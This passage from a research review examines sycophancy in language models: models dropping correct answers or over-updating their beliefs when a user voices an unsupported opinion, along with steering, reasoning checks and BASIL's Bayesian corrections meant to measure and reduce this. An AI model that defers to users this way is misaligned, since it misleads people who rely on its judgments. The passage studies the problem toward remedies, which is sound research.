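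Steering worked no better here than in the earlier experiments. The strongest setting cut Qwen3-4B's rate of abandoning right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut its rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Because of cost, Lee mostly tested steering on models that answered without reasoning, so it is still unknown whether steering would be more selective with long replies.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a newer, stricter check on a model's reasoning process and tests it with GPT-5.1 on 500 school mathematics problems, each presented once with a wrong hint and once with a valid one. Four ordinary self-correction methods accepted 8% to 11% of the wrong hints and all of the valid ones. The new check accepted none of the wrong hints and 88% of the valid ones. When it rejected a hint, the model worked out the problem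 again, which mostly used extra tokens rather than reducing accuracy. Some trade-off remains, but it is much milder than in the small models. Mathematics is also a favourable case because a model can check each step, which it can't do with a share price forecast.

### How much updating is too much

A count of changed answers cannot show whether a model changed its confidence too much. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a user's unsupported claim multiplied Llama's odds on a wrong answer by about 270 (a log-odds change of 5.59). A claim from a source that picks the right one of four options 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three, should multiply the odds by 27.

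In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured excessive updating without needing to know the right answer. They asked a model how likely an outcome was, how likely some evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Suppose a model starts at 50% and puts the chance of seeing the evidence at 60% if the outcome occurs and 30% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, its belief should rise to 67%. A model that answers 80% has updated too much given its own estimates, and one that answers 55% has updated too little. The researchers repeated the last question after adding that a third person expected the outcome, and again after adding that the user did. Comparing these two versions separates the effect of the opinion being the user's from the effect of hearing any opinion. The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end and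 judging whether actions were moral or socially acceptable.

All six models in the main comparison moved further for the user than for the third person, but the size of the difference varied widely. The difference would move a belief from 50% to 76% in Llama-3.2-1B and only to 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

The user's opinion increased errors when a model had already over-updated and usually reduced them when it had under-updated. This follows almost automatically from the definitions, since raising a belief that is already too high makes it worse. It still matters for designing a remedy, because if a model gives evidence too little weight, a user's encouragement may happen to push it closer to the right belief. Removing only the sycophancy would then expose the model's tendency to underweight evidence.

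Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of correction. The first adjusted the models' starting beliefs to match real outcomes, then multiplied their later odds by the same factor:

corrected later odds = stated later odds × (corrected starting odds / stated starting odds)

The average error fell, but the formula doesn't change how much weight the model gives the evidence. It multiplies the odds for the model's belief and the Bayesian target by the same factor, so the gap between them in log odds stays the same. The error probably fell because the same gap in log odds is a smaller gap in percentages near 0% or 100%. The sycophancy scores, which use log odds, hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B's went from 0.551 to 0.545. This correction therefore suits a model with a wrong starting point, like Model A, but not one that weighs evidence unequally, like Model B.

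The second correction trained Llama-3.2-1B toward answers that fitted its own stated probabilities. Unlike Bayesian teaching, this needs no outside model of the task. Both versions of the training reduced the error and made the user's opinion less influential relative to a third person's. One version, which imitated the model's most consistent answers, also made the model follow third persons more. Under one way of asking for probabilities, the total effect of a user's opinion was therefore larger after training than before (0.774 compared with 0.505 in log odds). The other version, which used preference pairs, reduced the total effect under both ways of asking. These results come from a single model with one billion parameters, so the method is promising but not yet proven.

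### What carries over to built-in preferences

Apart from BASIL, these experiments used questions with known answers, and the models had to defend or correct facts. A model that favours technology shares when the evidence is balanced is defending a preference instead. Its responses to a reason to sell and to a textbook's correction may depend on some of the same weights, since the reason and the correction are both claims in the prompt that oppose its first choice. This is an inference, because none of the experiments tested preferences of this kind.

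One model, Qwen3-8B, appears in both lines of work. It leaned strongly toward buying in Park and colleagues' stock test, and it was the least likely of Ma and colleagues' four models to yield or to update. A single model can't establish a connection, but this pattern is what we would expect if stubbornness about stocks and about facts had a common source.

If the two habits do share a source, training a stubborn investment model to accept more counter-evidence could also make it follow a client's hunch, and training it to ignore hunches could make it slower to react to bad results. Correcting the lean directly looks safer, because Park and colleagues' dial removed most of it while leaving the slope of the evidence curve nearly unchanged.

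Two of the more successful training methods may not transfer well. The model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied most closely learned to switch when it found the other answer more plausible. When a model chooses between shares, it may find the one it already prefers more plausible, so the same rule could protect the preference. BASIL's training rewards a model for reasoning consistently from its own starting belief, so a model that starts at 80% for buying can be consistent and still biased.

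A direct test would combine the two designs. After a model has made a decision based on a mix of reasons to buy and sell, the tester could reply with an objection without a reason in some trials and with a further reason in others, both before and after each remedy. If the tester objected to decisions the evidence supports as well as to ones it opposes, the results would show whether the model had become more responsive to evidence or just easier to sway.
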